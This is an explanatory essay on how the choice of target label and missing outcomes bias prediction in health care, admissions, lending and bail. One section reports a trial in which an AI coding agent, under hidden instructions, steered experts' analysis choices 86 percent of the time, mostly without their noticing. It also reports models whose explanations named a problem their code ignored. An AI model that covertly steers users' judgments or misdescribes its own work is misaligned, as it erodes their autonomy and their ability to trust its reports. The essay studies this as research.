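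Later research suggests that the hospital was not an isolated case. *Multi-target multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels et al., 2023) compared two sources of arbitrariness on a health-care dataset: the choice of target and the choice among almost equally accurate models for that target. The choice of target could affect who was selected more than the choice of model. This is a reason for developers, who spend much of their time comparing models, to spend more of it comparing targets.

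### When an AI agent suggests the outcome

Data scientists increasingly do this work with an AI agent, a program that writes and runs the analysis and discusses the choices along the way. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the expert still decides what to measure. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested that assumption in a randomised trial. The full account is by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

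*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They worked with the agent Claude Code for about an hour and then recommended whether to expand the programme or end it. They had to make four choices, each with two defensible answers. One was whether to measure the outcome as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost. The others were how to compare farms, which farms to include and how to weight them.

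For each choice, a coin flip decided which answer the agent would favour. The agent had instructions, hidden from the participants, to argue for that answer. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, it also had instructions to stay honest, to leave the data alone and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. Participants who ignored the agent would have matched it about half the time. The actual participants matched it 86 percent of the time across the four choices. For the outcome measure, Zhang and Coston cite 92 percent.

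The participants' own accounts would not have revealed this. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments when asked to justify their choices, sometimes almost word for word, while only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one.

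Both answers to each question were reasonable, so following the agent was not an error, and someone with no strong view has little reason to resist a good argument. The trial doesn't show that experts would accept a plainly bad outcome measure. It was also small and used an invented subject, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But an effect of this size is hard to attribute to chance or to late registration. Label choice is also often a choice between reasonable options. There were good arguments for both cost and chronic conditions, and the choice between them nearly doubled one group's share of the places.

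A coin flip set the agent's preference in the trial. Outside the trial, the preference comes from the model's training, and Zhang and Coston provide some evidence of what it might be. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for risk prediction in child welfare, health care and employment. In each setting, past decisions had affected the recorded outcome. In the child-welfare task, for example, families that the agency investigated also received services, which could reduce the chance of another report. An agency deciding whom to investigate needs to know the risk without those services.

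When the request gave no hint of the problem, none of the six older models wrote code that addressed it in child welfare or health care. The five newer models did so in 23 percent of their child-welfare responses, 2 percent of their health-care responses and 78 percent of their employment responses. Otherwise, the models predicted the column as recorded. In 57 percent of the newer models' child-welfare responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not address it. When the request included a short description of how decisions affected outcomes, the newer models almost always wrote suitable code.

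That experiment concerned outcomes changed by a decision, and Zhang and Coston leave badly chosen proxies to future work. But a model that accepts the recorded column when a decision has changed the outcome would probably also accept it when the column is a bad proxy. Turner suggests giving the agent standing instructions to point out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. This seems sensible, but the trial did not test it, and an agent that favors one option could still present the alternatives unevenly.

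### Repairing the label, or the inputs

The most direct fix is to train on a better label, as the manufacturer did. A team that can't collect the better label for everyone can still collect it for some. One data scientist whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed wanted to know whether changes to an online maths platform helped weak readers, but had proper reading scores from only a small fraction of schools. The team used pupils' behaviour in an early lesson to predict reading ability, and checked the predictions against the scores it had.

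Sometimes there is no better label to be had. A university that wants to admit good applicants may have only its own past decisions to learn from, and those may have favoured some groups. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, propose keeping the flawed label and restricting the inputs. The usual way to feed essays and letters to a model is to convert them into a text embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text but has no readable meaning. The proposed method replaces this with a list of things that experts say they are looking for:

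1. Admissions staff and researchers draw up a rubric from the official scoring guide. They compare early results with the officers' judgements and add whatever they have missed. For one master's programme in public policy, this produced 396 features, of which 335 came from transcripts, 39 from recommendation letters, 14 from essays and 8 from résumés.
2. A language model reads each application and fills in the features, such as a grade in calculus or the strength of a recommender's endorsement. Gender and other demographic traits are not on the list.
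3. An ordinary regression model learns to predict the past scores from these features alone.

To test the method, the researchers took 1,112 real applications and treated the officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20, as the truth. They then corrupted the scores by adding an average of b points for men and subtracting the same for women. They trained models on the corrupted scores and measured bias by giving each model a male and a female version of the same application, with the names, pronouns and similar signals changed. For a model that predicts the corrupted label as well as its inputs allow, they proved that

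bias = bias with the true label + 2b × g,

where g is how much more likely the male version looks to belong to a man, judging by the model's inputs. With text embeddings, g was 0.91. An advantage of one point therefore added about 1.8 points to the gap between two otherwise identical applicants. If the inputs contain no trace of gender, g is zero and the added bias disappears.

A model could still tell men from women after the researchers removed names and pronouns before making the embedding. Its AU-ROC was 0.81, compared with 0.996 for the original text and 0.62 for the rubric features. When the researchers gave men the largest advantage, 2.5 points, and admitted the top fifth of applicants, the text-embedding model selected almost no women. Models based on the rubric showed virtually no bias between the two versions at any level of advantage. They also selected the classes with the most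 women and the highest true scores of all the methods tested.

Adding the text embedding to the rubric made predictions closer to the corrupted scores and further from the true ones. Much of the information the embedding added was about gender, which was useful only for predicting the corruption. Michael Zanger-Tishler, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel had shown more generally in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) that dropping an input can improve predictions of the true outcome when the label is biased. A developer who chooses inputs by how well they predict the label will therefore keep inputs that make predictions of the true outcome worse.

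The test favoured the method in one respect, because the officers had produced the "true" scores using the same guide that supplied the rubric. The rubric could therefore be expected to recover those scores well. Isley and colleagues partly address this objection with a second outcome, the first-year grades of students who enrolled. They corrupted those grades in the same way, and the rubric again selected students with better real grades than the text embedding did. However, both tests come from one programme, and the researchers used only one family of language models to fill in the rubric.

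A rubric can also cause problems. If the experts forget something important, the model can't take it into account, and other features may stand in for it. In some medical settings, group membership helps to predict risk, and a rubric that leaves it out could make care worse. The most serious weakness appeared when the researchers changed the corruption from favouring men directly to favouring applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric models still passed the test with male and female versions. But the majors were on the rubric, so the models learned to overvalue them, and as the advantage grew, the quality of the class they selected eventually fell below that of the class selected by the text-embedding model.

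The hospital's problem resembles the one with majors. Even if its doctors had drawn up a careful rubric of diagnoses and laboratory results, a model that the developer trained to predict cost would have learned to weight each condition by the spending that usually follows it. It would have given little weight to illnesses that go untreated.

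## Credit: repayment is seen only for people who got a loan

A lender has no repayment record for the people it turns down, whereas the hospital that predicted cost had a spending figure for every patient, including those it left out of its programme. A credit model therefore learns only from approved borrowers, but the lender uses it to score every applicant. Even for approved borrowers, the label depends on how late a payment must be before the lender counts the loan as bad.

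### Which late payers count as defaults

Individual lenders can depart from the usual credit-bureau rule of 90 days late within 24 months. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain and counted a customer as bad after at least three consecutive months of delinquency. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) uses personal-loan records from Commonwealth Bank of Australia that show whether a borrower defaulted within five months. A short window gives quicker feedback but misses later defaults. If a bank combined a 90-day rule with a five-month window, it would identify only borrowers who stopped paying in roughly the first two months.

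Some accounts fit neither class well, such as one that was 60 days late once and then recovered. Scorecard builders often call these accounts indeterminate and leave them out of the training data. Suppose 850 of 1,000 accounts are clearly good, 50 are clearly bad and 100 are indeterminate. The bad rate is 5 percent if the lender counts the indeterminate accounts as good, 15 percent if it counts them as bad and 5.6 percent if it drops them. Dropping them from the test data as well makes the model look more accurate than it is, because only the easy cases remain. The lender has to score every applicant, since nobody knows in advance whose account will turn out to be indeterminate.

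Whichever definition a lender picks, a borrower who misses a payment because their wages were late gets the same label as one who refuses to pay. The label doesn't show whether the loan left the borrower better off, or how much the lender earned from the customer over the years, although those earnings are usually why the lender makes loans.

### A British lender that rewarded staff for avoiding early defaults

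In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) show what can happen when loan decisions are based on early default but the lender's profit depends on something else. They studied a British lender whose first loans averaged about £290 over five and a half months, at annual interest rates above 600 percent. In its branches, a loan examiner checked each new applicant's credit history, asked some questions and approved or rejected the applicant on the spot. The company set the loan amount and terms. Examiners earned a bonus that rose with the number of loans they issued and fell with the number that defaulted within the first few months. Rewarding them for long-run results was probably impractical, because staff turnover was 62 percent over six months.

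Most of the company's profit came later. After a month, customers in good standing could top up their loan to the original amount, and many did so repeatedly over the next year or two. Repayment of the first loan explained only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit. Early default was therefore a proxy outcome for profit, although people rather than a model made the predictions.

Dobbie and colleagues wanted to know whether examiners held some groups to a stricter standard. Average profits can't show this, because they include customers whom any examiner would have approved. The test needs profits from marginal applicants, who would get a loan from a lenient examiner but not from a strict one. The company assigned new applicants by blind rotation, with immigrants going to examiners of the same background, so lenient and strict examiners saw similar people. If a lenient examiner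 lends to 70 of 100 applicants and a strict one to 60, and the lenient examiner's group brings in £3,000 more, the ten extra loans earned £300 each on average. The researchers applied this reasoning statistically to 45,507 first-time applications and 254 examiners.

Over the long run, the company made £197 on each marginal native-born borrower and £570 more than that on each marginal immigrant. It made £340 on each marginal younger borrower and £348 more than that on each marginal older one. Profits from women and men were about the same. The company was turning away immigrants and older people who would have earned it more than some of the customers it accepted.

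None of the groups differed significantly in early default, the outcome that determined the bonus, but the estimates are imprecise. For immigrants, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way. Better evidence comes from how the examiners ranked applicants. The second most lenient fifth of examiners rejected 8.5 percentage points more applicants than the most lenient fifth. Their default rate was 2.3 percentage points lower, but they also made £29 less profit per applicant. Rejecting the extra applicants at random would have been more profitable. A machine-learning model trained on long-run profit would have raised profit by £38 per applicant with the same number of extra rejections.

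The groups that lost out were more likely to default early than other applicants who were equally profitable in the long run. Dobbie and colleagues suggest that these groups had less cash to cover a sudden expense, but lacked the data to test this. Prejudice is a less likely explanation, since immigrants mostly met examiners who shared their background. A model trained on early default would probably have rejected many of the same people, because it would have had the same target as the examiners.

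Long-run profit is a better label for the company but may not be for borrowers, since a customer who keeps topping up a loan at 600 percent interest is profitable but may be going deeper into debt. The researchers could not estimate whether the extra loans would have helped the recipients. They estimated that lending based on predicted long-run profit would have earned the company 21 percent more per applicant. To get that figure, they had to assume profits for the rejected applicants, using a model trained only on people who got loans.

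### What selective labels hide

Let D = 1 when the lender makes a loan and D = 0 when it doesn't. Let Y = 1 if the applicant would default on the loan if she got it, and Y = 0 if she would repay. The lender has *selective labels* because it observes Y only when D = 1. Its records can tell it

P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1),

the default risk of approved borrowers with inputs X, but it needs P(Y = 1 | X), the risk of everyone with those inputs who applies.

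Suppose that 1,000 people apply. The lender approves 600, of whom 5 percent default, and rejects 400, of whom 15 percent would have defaulted. The default rate for all applicants is

P(Y = 1) = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09.

The lender sees 30 defaults, a rate of 5 percent, but if it had lent to every applicant, it would have seen 90, a rate of 9 percent. It was right that the 400 people it rejected were riskier, but 340 of them would have repaid, and it can't tell which ones. A rejected applicant may learn the reasons for the decision, but without the loan she can't show that she would have repaid it.

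The gap can be much larger in practice. Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have rejected. Kozodoi and colleagues report that 66 percent of these loans went bad, compared with 39 percent of the loans Monedo had approved in the usual way. Monedo had historically accepted 20 to 40 percent of applicants. If the two samples are otherwise comparable, between 73 and 84 percent of loans to the people it rejected would have gone bad.

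How badly the missing outcomes mislead a model depends on how the lender chose whom to approve. Suppose a computer approved the 600 applicants with the best scores, and the new model has all the inputs that went into those scores. Among people with the same inputs, approval then has no connection with repayment. Statisticians call such outcomes *missing at random*, which in symbols means

P(D = 1 | X, Y) = P(D = 1 | X).

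The relationship between inputs and default is then the same for everyone. But under a strict cut-off, nobody with a score below it gets a loan, so the model has to extrapolate from people above it, and the data can't show whether the same relationship holds for people below.

Suppose instead that all 1,000 applicants look identical to the model, and that loan officers chose 600 of them after an interview. The officers must have noticed something, because the people they rejected were three times as likely to default. A model trained on the approved borrowers will give everyone a risk of 5 percent. If the lender replaces the interviews with this model and a cut-off of 6 percent, it will approve all 1,000 people, and 9 percent of them will default.

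In this version the outcomes are *missing not at random*. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of staff who reject an applicant because of a court judgment that isn't among the model's inputs. The same problem arises when a lender loses access to an input it used in earlier decisions. A lender can't easily tell which situation it is in, because the factors that would settle the question are missing from its data.

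### Remedies and what they assume

The oldest remedy is *reject inference*, which estimates outcomes for rejected applicants and adds them to the training data. A crude version labels all of these applicants as defaulters, which in the example would mislabel 340 people who would have repaid. Another version trains a model on approved borrowers and labels rejected applicants as defaulters if their predicted risk is above a threshold. *Parceling* sorts rejected applicants into bands by score and gives each band a default rate, which the analyst can set higher than the rate among approved borrowers in the same band. The higher rate can account for what loan officers noticed, but only if the analyst guesses the right increase. The Heckman model, named after the economist James Heckman, estimates approval and default together. It was designed for outcomes that are missing not at random, and its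 standard form assumes that the unexplained parts of approval and default follow a normal distribution.

*Reweighting* uses only observed outcomes. If 100 people with short credit histories applied and 20 got a loan, each of the 20 counts five times in training. This assumes that outcomes are missing at random, and it can't help with the kinds of applicants the lender never approves.

An analyst can avoid both kinds of guess by calculating *bounds*. The 400 rejected applicants might all have repaid or all have defaulted, so the overall default rate in the example lies between 3 and 43 percent. That range is certain but too wide to be much use. If the lender assumes that rejected applicants are at least as risky as approved ones, and that no more than 30 percent of them would default, the range narrows to between 5 and 15 percent.

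Lending to a few applicants chosen at random is the only one of these remedies that produces new repayment records. If the lender in the example approved 40 of the 400 at random, it could expect about six defaults and would have to bear the losses. The resulting estimate of the default rate would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Where applicants are randomly assigned to lenient or strict staff, as at the British company, the loans made by lenient staff provide some of the same information at no extra cost. Researchers have used differences in judges' release rates in the same way. Neither source covers people whom even the most lenient staff member or judge would turn down.

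Monedo's random loans let Kozodoi and colleagues test several of these remedies on people like those who apply. They trained models with each remedy and calculated the share of bad loans among the applicants each model rated safest, averaged over acceptance rates from 20 to 40 percent.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | Bad rate among those accepted |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 23.9% |
| Label them all as bad | 31.4% |
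| Label them by a risk threshold | 24.6% |
| Parceling | 24.0% |
| Heckman model | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 22.1% |

The researchers' own method, bias-aware self-learning, first sets aside the rejected applicants who least resemble approved borrowers, because their outcomes are hard to predict, and those who most resemble them, because they add little information. A simple model then labels only the remaining applicants whose outcomes it predicts most confidently, and a more powerful model trains on the enlarged data. The process repeats until estimated performance stops improving.

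Apart from labeling everyone as bad, the established methods in the table changed the bad rate by less than one percentage point. The new method lowered it by 1.8 points, a useful gain in a business with such high losses, but its designers tested it themselves, and only on one lender's customers. They conclude that reject inference has "modest potential". In their simulations, the benefit disappeared when the lender accepted more than about a fifth of applicants, although that limit depends on how many of the applicants are good risks.

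*Reject Inference*, an abstract on the fairness of these methods, describes a debate between sceptics who attribute any benefit to chance and specialists who see moderate gains. The sceptics have a good argument when a model trained on approved borrowers supplies the labels. Those labels contain no new facts about repayment, so a new model trained on them mostly reproduces the old model's predictions. Any real improvement has to come from the analyst's assumptions or from a better way of fitting the data. The Monedo results support the sceptics on most of the older methods, but the gain from the new one was too consistent to be chance.

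Lenders may gain more from correcting how they test a model. When Kozodoi and colleagues estimated AU-ROC from approved borrowers alone, the estimate was typically off by 0.12. Including rejected applicants in the test reduced the error to 0.01. They used an earlier scoring model to give each rejected applicant a probability of default, then drew a random outcome from that probability. They measured the model's performance on many such draws and averaged the results. This method assumes that the earlier scores are a reasonable guide to risk, though in simulations it was still more accurate than ignoring rejected applicants when the scores were quite poor. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that a lender could raise profit by about 8 percent by using the method to choose its acceptance rate.

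### Retraining on accepted applicants

Lenders retrain their models as new loans mature. If they train only on the people they approved, the current model determines who can appear in the next model's training data.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, use a small example to prove how far wrong this can go. In lending terms, 90 percent of applicants are new to credit, 10 percent have a credit history, and all of them would repay. The model has one weight, θ, which can range from zero to some maximum. It adds θ to the score of people with a history and subtracts θ from the score of newcomers. A higher score means a higher predicted chance of repayment, and the lender approves anyone who scores zero or more.

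If the lender could see everyone's outcome, it would set θ to zero, because any higher value makes the predictions worse for the newcomers, who are the large majority. It would then approve everyone. But if it starts with θ even slightly above zero, it rejects all the newcomers. Its records then contain only people with a history, all of whom repaid, and the maximum value of θ fits those records best. After retraining, the model rates newcomers as the worst possible risks, although none of them has ever defaulted.

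This model is artificially crude because it can't give both groups a high score. A realistic model could, but nothing in records without newcomers would lead it to do so. The example doesn't depend on a change in applicants' behaviour, so a lender can't rule out the problem by showing that the market is stable.

The remedy that Valdrighi and colleagues propose is a form of bounds. For each rejected applicant, the lender sets a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the chance of repayment, and trains the model against a cautious estimate of its errors within that range. For a standard logistic model, they prove that one round of retraining ends no further from the model the lender would have built with every outcome than

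(R / γ) × E[(1 − D)(u − l)],

where R limits the size of the inputs, γ describes the curvature of the penalty for errors, and E is the average over all applicants. The average counts only rejected applicants, because 1 − D is zero for the others. With no knowledge at all, l is 0 and u is 1 for each of them, so in the example with 400 rejections the average is 0.4. It shrinks as the lender rejects fewer people or learns more about them. In lending simulations, this method came close to retraining with every outcome available.

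Many real people are in the same position as the newcomers in the example. *Presumption of Creditworthiness*, a law review article, reports that more than 32 million American adults lack a usable credit score, including over a quarter of Black and Latino adults. People generally need a credit history to get credit on fair terms, but they can't build one without credit. Lenders have traditionally treated people with no record much like people with a bad one, although recent studies found that a substantial number of those with no record are very likely to repay. Some take expensive loans elsewhere, and the high cost makes default more likely. A model trained on those loans would overestimate the same people's risk of defaulting on a cheaper loan.

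The article proposes that lenders offer first-time borrowers terms similar to those for people with very good scores. This would also produce repayment data that lenders now lack. It would cost them more than approving a few applicants at random, and they would need to know how quickly losses on first loans fall as borrowers build up a record.

### Fairness among borrowers and among applicants

Missing outcomes also affect comparisons between groups. Suppose that the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example belong to two groups of 500.

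| Group | Approved | Defaulted | Rejected | Would have defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 20 | 100 | 15 |
| B | 200 | 10 | 300 | 45 |

Among approved borrowers, the default rate was 5 percent in both groups. But of the people who would have repaid, the lender approved 82 percent in group A (380 of 465) and 43 percent in group B (190 of 445), so a creditworthy person in group B was about half as likely to get a loan as one in group A.

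The lender can't see this in its repayment records. If it calculates the same measure using only approved borrowers, it will find that it approved 100 percent of the good payers in both groups, because everyone in those records got a loan. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that this measure always shows a gap of zero among accepted people, however unequal the decisions were. It also proves that for two other common measures, a gap of zero among accepted people doesn't guarantee a gap of zero overall.

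Coston and colleagues examined the difference using the Australian bank's data on 7,414 applications from people new to the bank. The bank funded 44.9 percent of them, and 2 percent of those loans defaulted within five months. Applicants from disadvantaged regions made up 21.7 percent of all applicants but 19.7 percent of those who got a loan. Some of that gap may reflect applicants' own choices, since an application counts as funded only if the applicant accepted the bank's offer.

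Nobody knew whether the unfunded applicants would have repaid, so the researchers simulated it. They fitted models of funding and default to a fifth of the real applications and used them to generate artificial decisions and outcomes. They then gave each method they tested only the outcomes of applicants with simulated funding. For every method, the gap in average predicted risk between disadvantaged regions and other regions was smaller among funded applicants than among all applicants. A lender that approves mainly low-risk people will have mainly low-risk borrowers from every region, so its borrowers differ less from each other than its applicants do. The simulation assumes that the bank's decisions depended only on the recorded inputs. If staff also relied on information that isn't in the data, the true gap could be larger or smaller.

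Estimating the missing outcomes doesn't necessarily fix the comparison. In the example, 93 percent of group A and 89 percent of group B would repay. Suppose that the lender assumes a default rate of 5 percent for everyone it rejected, because that is the rate it sees. Both groups then appear to have a repayment rate of 95 percent, and the gap of 4 points disappears. Valdrighi and colleagues give the general formula for this measure:

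measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀),

where the gap is group 1's repayment rate minus group 0's, r is the share of each group that the lender rejected, and ε is the average amount by which it overestimates repayment among them. With B as group 1, the true gap is −4 points. The lender is too optimistic by 10 points about rejected people in both groups, but it rejected 60 percent of B and 20 percent of A. The errors therefore add 6 points to B's rate and 2 to A's, which cancels the gap exactly. An estimate can be equally wrong about every rejected person and still distort the comparison between groups.

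Here the error hid a difference in repayment, but it can also exaggerate one. If the lender labels all rejected applicants as bad, the repayment rate appears to be 38 percent for group B and 76 percent for group A. *Reject Inference* warns of this danger when past decisions were unfair and a protected group is over-represented among rejected applicants.

Some conclusions hold whatever the missing outcomes are. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, consider the case where accuracy means the share of correct decisions in each group and fairness means similar approval rates. The observed data sometimes show that the current algorithm is inefficient, and the researchers can then construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, however the rejected applicants would have behaved. This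 is possible partly because a lender knows its approval rates for all applicants. To compare how often it approves people who would have repaid, it also needs outcomes for the people it rejected, so it has to make assumptions about those outcomes, accept a range of possible results, or lend to some of the people it would otherwise reject.

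## Bail: arrests and missed court dates as stand-ins for danger and flight

Bail judges, like lenders, are missing some outcomes, because a defendant in jail can't skip a hearing or commit a crime outside. Judges also have weaker records than lenders do on the people they release. A lender applies one rule about lateness to every account, but a crime appears in a defendant's file only if someone reports or witnesses it and the police then make an arrest.

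### What the law asks and what the tools predict

US law allows few reasons for holding a person before trial. The Supreme Court tied bail to the risk of flight in *Stack v. Boyle* (1951). In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), it upheld a federal law that also lets courts detain defendants when no conditions of release would keep other people reasonably safe. Bao, Zhou and colleagues note in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) that flight and violent crime are among the only concerns courts accept as grounds for detention.

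The tools predict broader events. The Public Safety Assessment predicts "new criminal activity," which need not be violent. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in bail and parole decisions, rates people from one to ten. Its developer's guide, quoted in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026), defines the outcome as a new misdemeanor or felony offense within two years. In practice, the records show arrests, and an arrest for shoplifting counts as much as one for armed robbery. Bao and colleagues add that the two years often run past the end of the case, so the COMPAS data that researchers use include arrests of people who were no longer awaiting trial.

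One practical reason developers use arrests for any offense is that arrests for violence are rare, so a model trained only on those has few examples to learn from. But a judge who sees "high risk" may well think of violence. Bao and colleagues cite a comparison of tools in which the predicted chance of rearrest for "high-risk" defendants ranged from 10 to 42 percent. At the low end, nine in ten people rated high-risk would not be rearrested for any offense.

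A score also doesn't address whether supervision or some other condition would make release safe enough, which is half of the question in *Salerno*. Under the guidelines for the Public Safety Assessment, courts should never use it to recommend detention. But according to Bao and colleagues, Cook County, Illinois, adopted the tool in 2015 and recommended detention for defendants with the highest score.

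### Missing court is not the same as fleeing

People often describe a tool that predicts missed court dates as measuring "flight risk". Fleeing means hiding or leaving to escape the case, but people miss court for many other reasons. Bao and colleagues cite surveys in which people blamed their schedules, their jobs and a lack of transport. *Addressing Court No-Shows Effectively*, by the US think tank R Street, reports a North Carolina study in which traffic misdemeanours, which few people go into hiding over, accounted for 82 percent of missed dates.

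Courts can also reduce absences without locking anyone up. *Failures to Appear*, a page on a campaign website about pretrial risk tools, cites a study in which text reminders cut missed court dates by 26 percent and a clearer summons form by 13 percent. The extra appearances probably came from people who hadn't planned to flee. The page also notes that jurisdictions define a failure to appear differently, which makes it hard to use as the outcome for a tool that many of them share.

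*Systemic Failure to Appear in Court* (Graef, Mayson and colleagues, 2023) uses ten years of Philadelphia cases to count absences by everyone a hearing needed. Defendants missed at least one hearing in 19 percent of cases, while an essential witness or a private lawyer missed at least one in 53 percent. The second figure combines several people per case, but police officers, victims, other witnesses and private lawyers each had a substantially higher rate than defendants. *Showing Up for Court*, an APPR interview with two of the researchers, gives rates of 31 percent for police officers and 47 percent for victims, rising to 69 percent for victims of domestic violence.

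Police officers attend court as part of their job, and nobody takes their absences as evidence that a third of them are fleeing. Lindsay Graef explains in the interview that night-shift officers have to sleep while the courts are sitting. Her co-author Megan Stevenson says that an officer may also stay away deliberately, because he was too rough during the arrest and doesn't want to discuss it in court. *Officers' Failure To Appear In Court Undermines Justice* (Graef, Mayson and colleagues, 2024) describes a federal investigation in Albuquerque into officers who allegedly took money to miss hearings so that drink-driving cases would collapse.

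The comparison somewhat favors defendants, because they risk an arrest warrant if they don't turn up, while witnesses almost never face one, and defendants in jail can hardly miss a hearing. Without these constraints, defendants' absence rate might be well above 19 percent. But people with no reason to flee also often miss court, so absence is weak evidence that a defendant wants to flee. Graef concludes that much of what looks like a defendant's risk is "really the system's own dysfunction and logistical barriers".

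Bao and colleagues point out that a model trained on all missed court dates, whatever the reason, is poorly suited to choosing between remedies such as childcare at the courthouse, help with transport and reminders. It can give the same score to a parent without a babysitter and someone who plans to flee, though detention makes sense only for the second.

### How an offence becomes an arrest

Rearrest has a similar problem as a measure of danger. For a single offence,

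P(arrest) = P(police learn of it) × P(police arrest the offender, once they know).

Both factors are well below one. In 2019, victims or others reported about two in five violent victimisations to the US police, according to survey figures in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021). In 2017, police made an arrest in 45.6 percent of the violent offences they knew about and 17.6 percent of the property offences, according to FBI figures in *Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019). If both figures for violence applied to the same offences, about 18 percent would lead to an arrest. This is a rough estimate because the surveys and the police define violence differently.

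Low arrest rates distort comparisons mainly because they are not the same for everyone. Suppose 30 of every 100 released defendants in each of two groups commit one offence. If police arrest 40 percent of the offenders in one group and 20 percent in the other, the rearrest rates are 12 and 6 percent. A model trained on rearrest will rate the first group as twice as dangerous, although both groups offend at the same rate.

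Groups can differ at each step between an offence and an arrest. People who distrust the police may not report a crime or help to identify the offender. Where officers patrol affects which offences they see. An officer who stops someone with a small amount of marijuana can arrest them or let them go.

Patrols and police discretion affect arrests most for drug offences, because buyers and sellers rarely report each other. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite estimates that Black people make up 12.5 percent of illegal drug users in the United States but 29 percent of drug arrests. Black and white people use marijuana about equally often, but police arrest Black people for possession at about twice the rate. Research in Seattle linked such a gap to where the police concentrated their resources. A tool that predicts any arrest therefore also learns from where police patrol and whom they choose to arrest.

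### Are arrests for violence more reliable?

Many researchers have therefore checked risk tools against violent arrests alone. Fogliato and colleagues set out the case for doing so. In victim surveys, the racial mix of attackers, as victims describe them, roughly matches that of people arrested for violence. Several studies of reported violent crime have also found that police are no more likely to arrest Black offenders than white ones. Officers also have less freedom to ignore a stabbing than marijuana possession.

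Fogliato and colleagues measured this using incident records that police in 16 states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept the about 3.5 million incidents that had one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or white. They then calculated the share of each type of offence that led to an arrest.

| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
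|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

White offenders had a higher arrest rate than Black offenders for every offence, the reverse of the pattern for drugs. Most of the gap comes from differences between places. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults, compared with 54 percent in and around Nashville. Within each area, they arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and 5 percent of those with a white offender, so the statewide gap was 20 percentage points. Detroit had a similar effect on the figures for Michigan.

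The researchers offer two explanations for low arrest rates where more of the offenders are Black. Police may put less effort into solving crimes with Black victims, or residents may cooperate less because of how the police have treated them in the past. The data can't distinguish between these explanations or rule out a third, that some police agencies don't record incidents unless they make an arrest.

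The results were also inconsistent in a regression that adjusted for weapons, injuries, location and other circumstances. White offenders were typically more likely than Black offenders to be arrested when the victim was white, but this difference shrank or reversed when the victim was Black. Brendan Lantz and Marin Wenger, whose work on the same national data Fogliato and colleagues describe, found that incidents with a Black offender were less likely overall to end in an arrest. But when a Black person and a white person committed a crime together, so that the place and the victim were the same, the Black offender was slightly more likely to be the one arrested.

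The Tennessee figures mean that an assault committed after release is about half as likely to be recorded as a rearrest in Memphis as in Nashville. A tool trained on both cities would tend to underestimate the danger from defendants in Memphis, most of whom are Black. It would also underestimate the danger from people who commit rape, because so few rapes lead to an arrest. The errors also affect the tool's inputs, since a defendant's criminal history records only the earlier times he was caught.

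These results cover only crimes that the police knew about, and the records mostly count Hispanic people as white. Some of the people arrested will have been innocent. Arrest for a violent offense is still a better measure of danger than arrest for any offense, because it is closer to the legal standard and depends less on an officer's discretion. It is much less reliable for comparing people from different places. Arrests are skewed against Black defendants for drug offenses but often skewed the other way for reported assaults, so no single discount to Black defendants' scores would correct a tool that predicts arrest for any offense.

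### The New York bail study

Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues made a strong case for using predictions in bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They studied more than half a million New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 and trained a model to predict missed court dates, because state law at the time required judges to consider only the risk of non-appearance. Judges had released almost half of the defendants the model placed in the riskiest 1 percent. Of those released, 56 percent missed court and 63 percent were rearrested.

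Like the study of British loan examiners, this one partly addresses the problem of missing outcomes by comparing lenient and strict judges who see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss court, and a strict judge releases 80 of 100, of whom 14 miss court. The calculation starts with the lenient judge's 90 and counts the 10 with the highest predicted risk as detained. If 7 of those 10 missed court, 11 absences remain among the other 80, three fewer than under the strict judge. Every outcome in this calculation is on record because the model selects only from defendants the lenient judge released.

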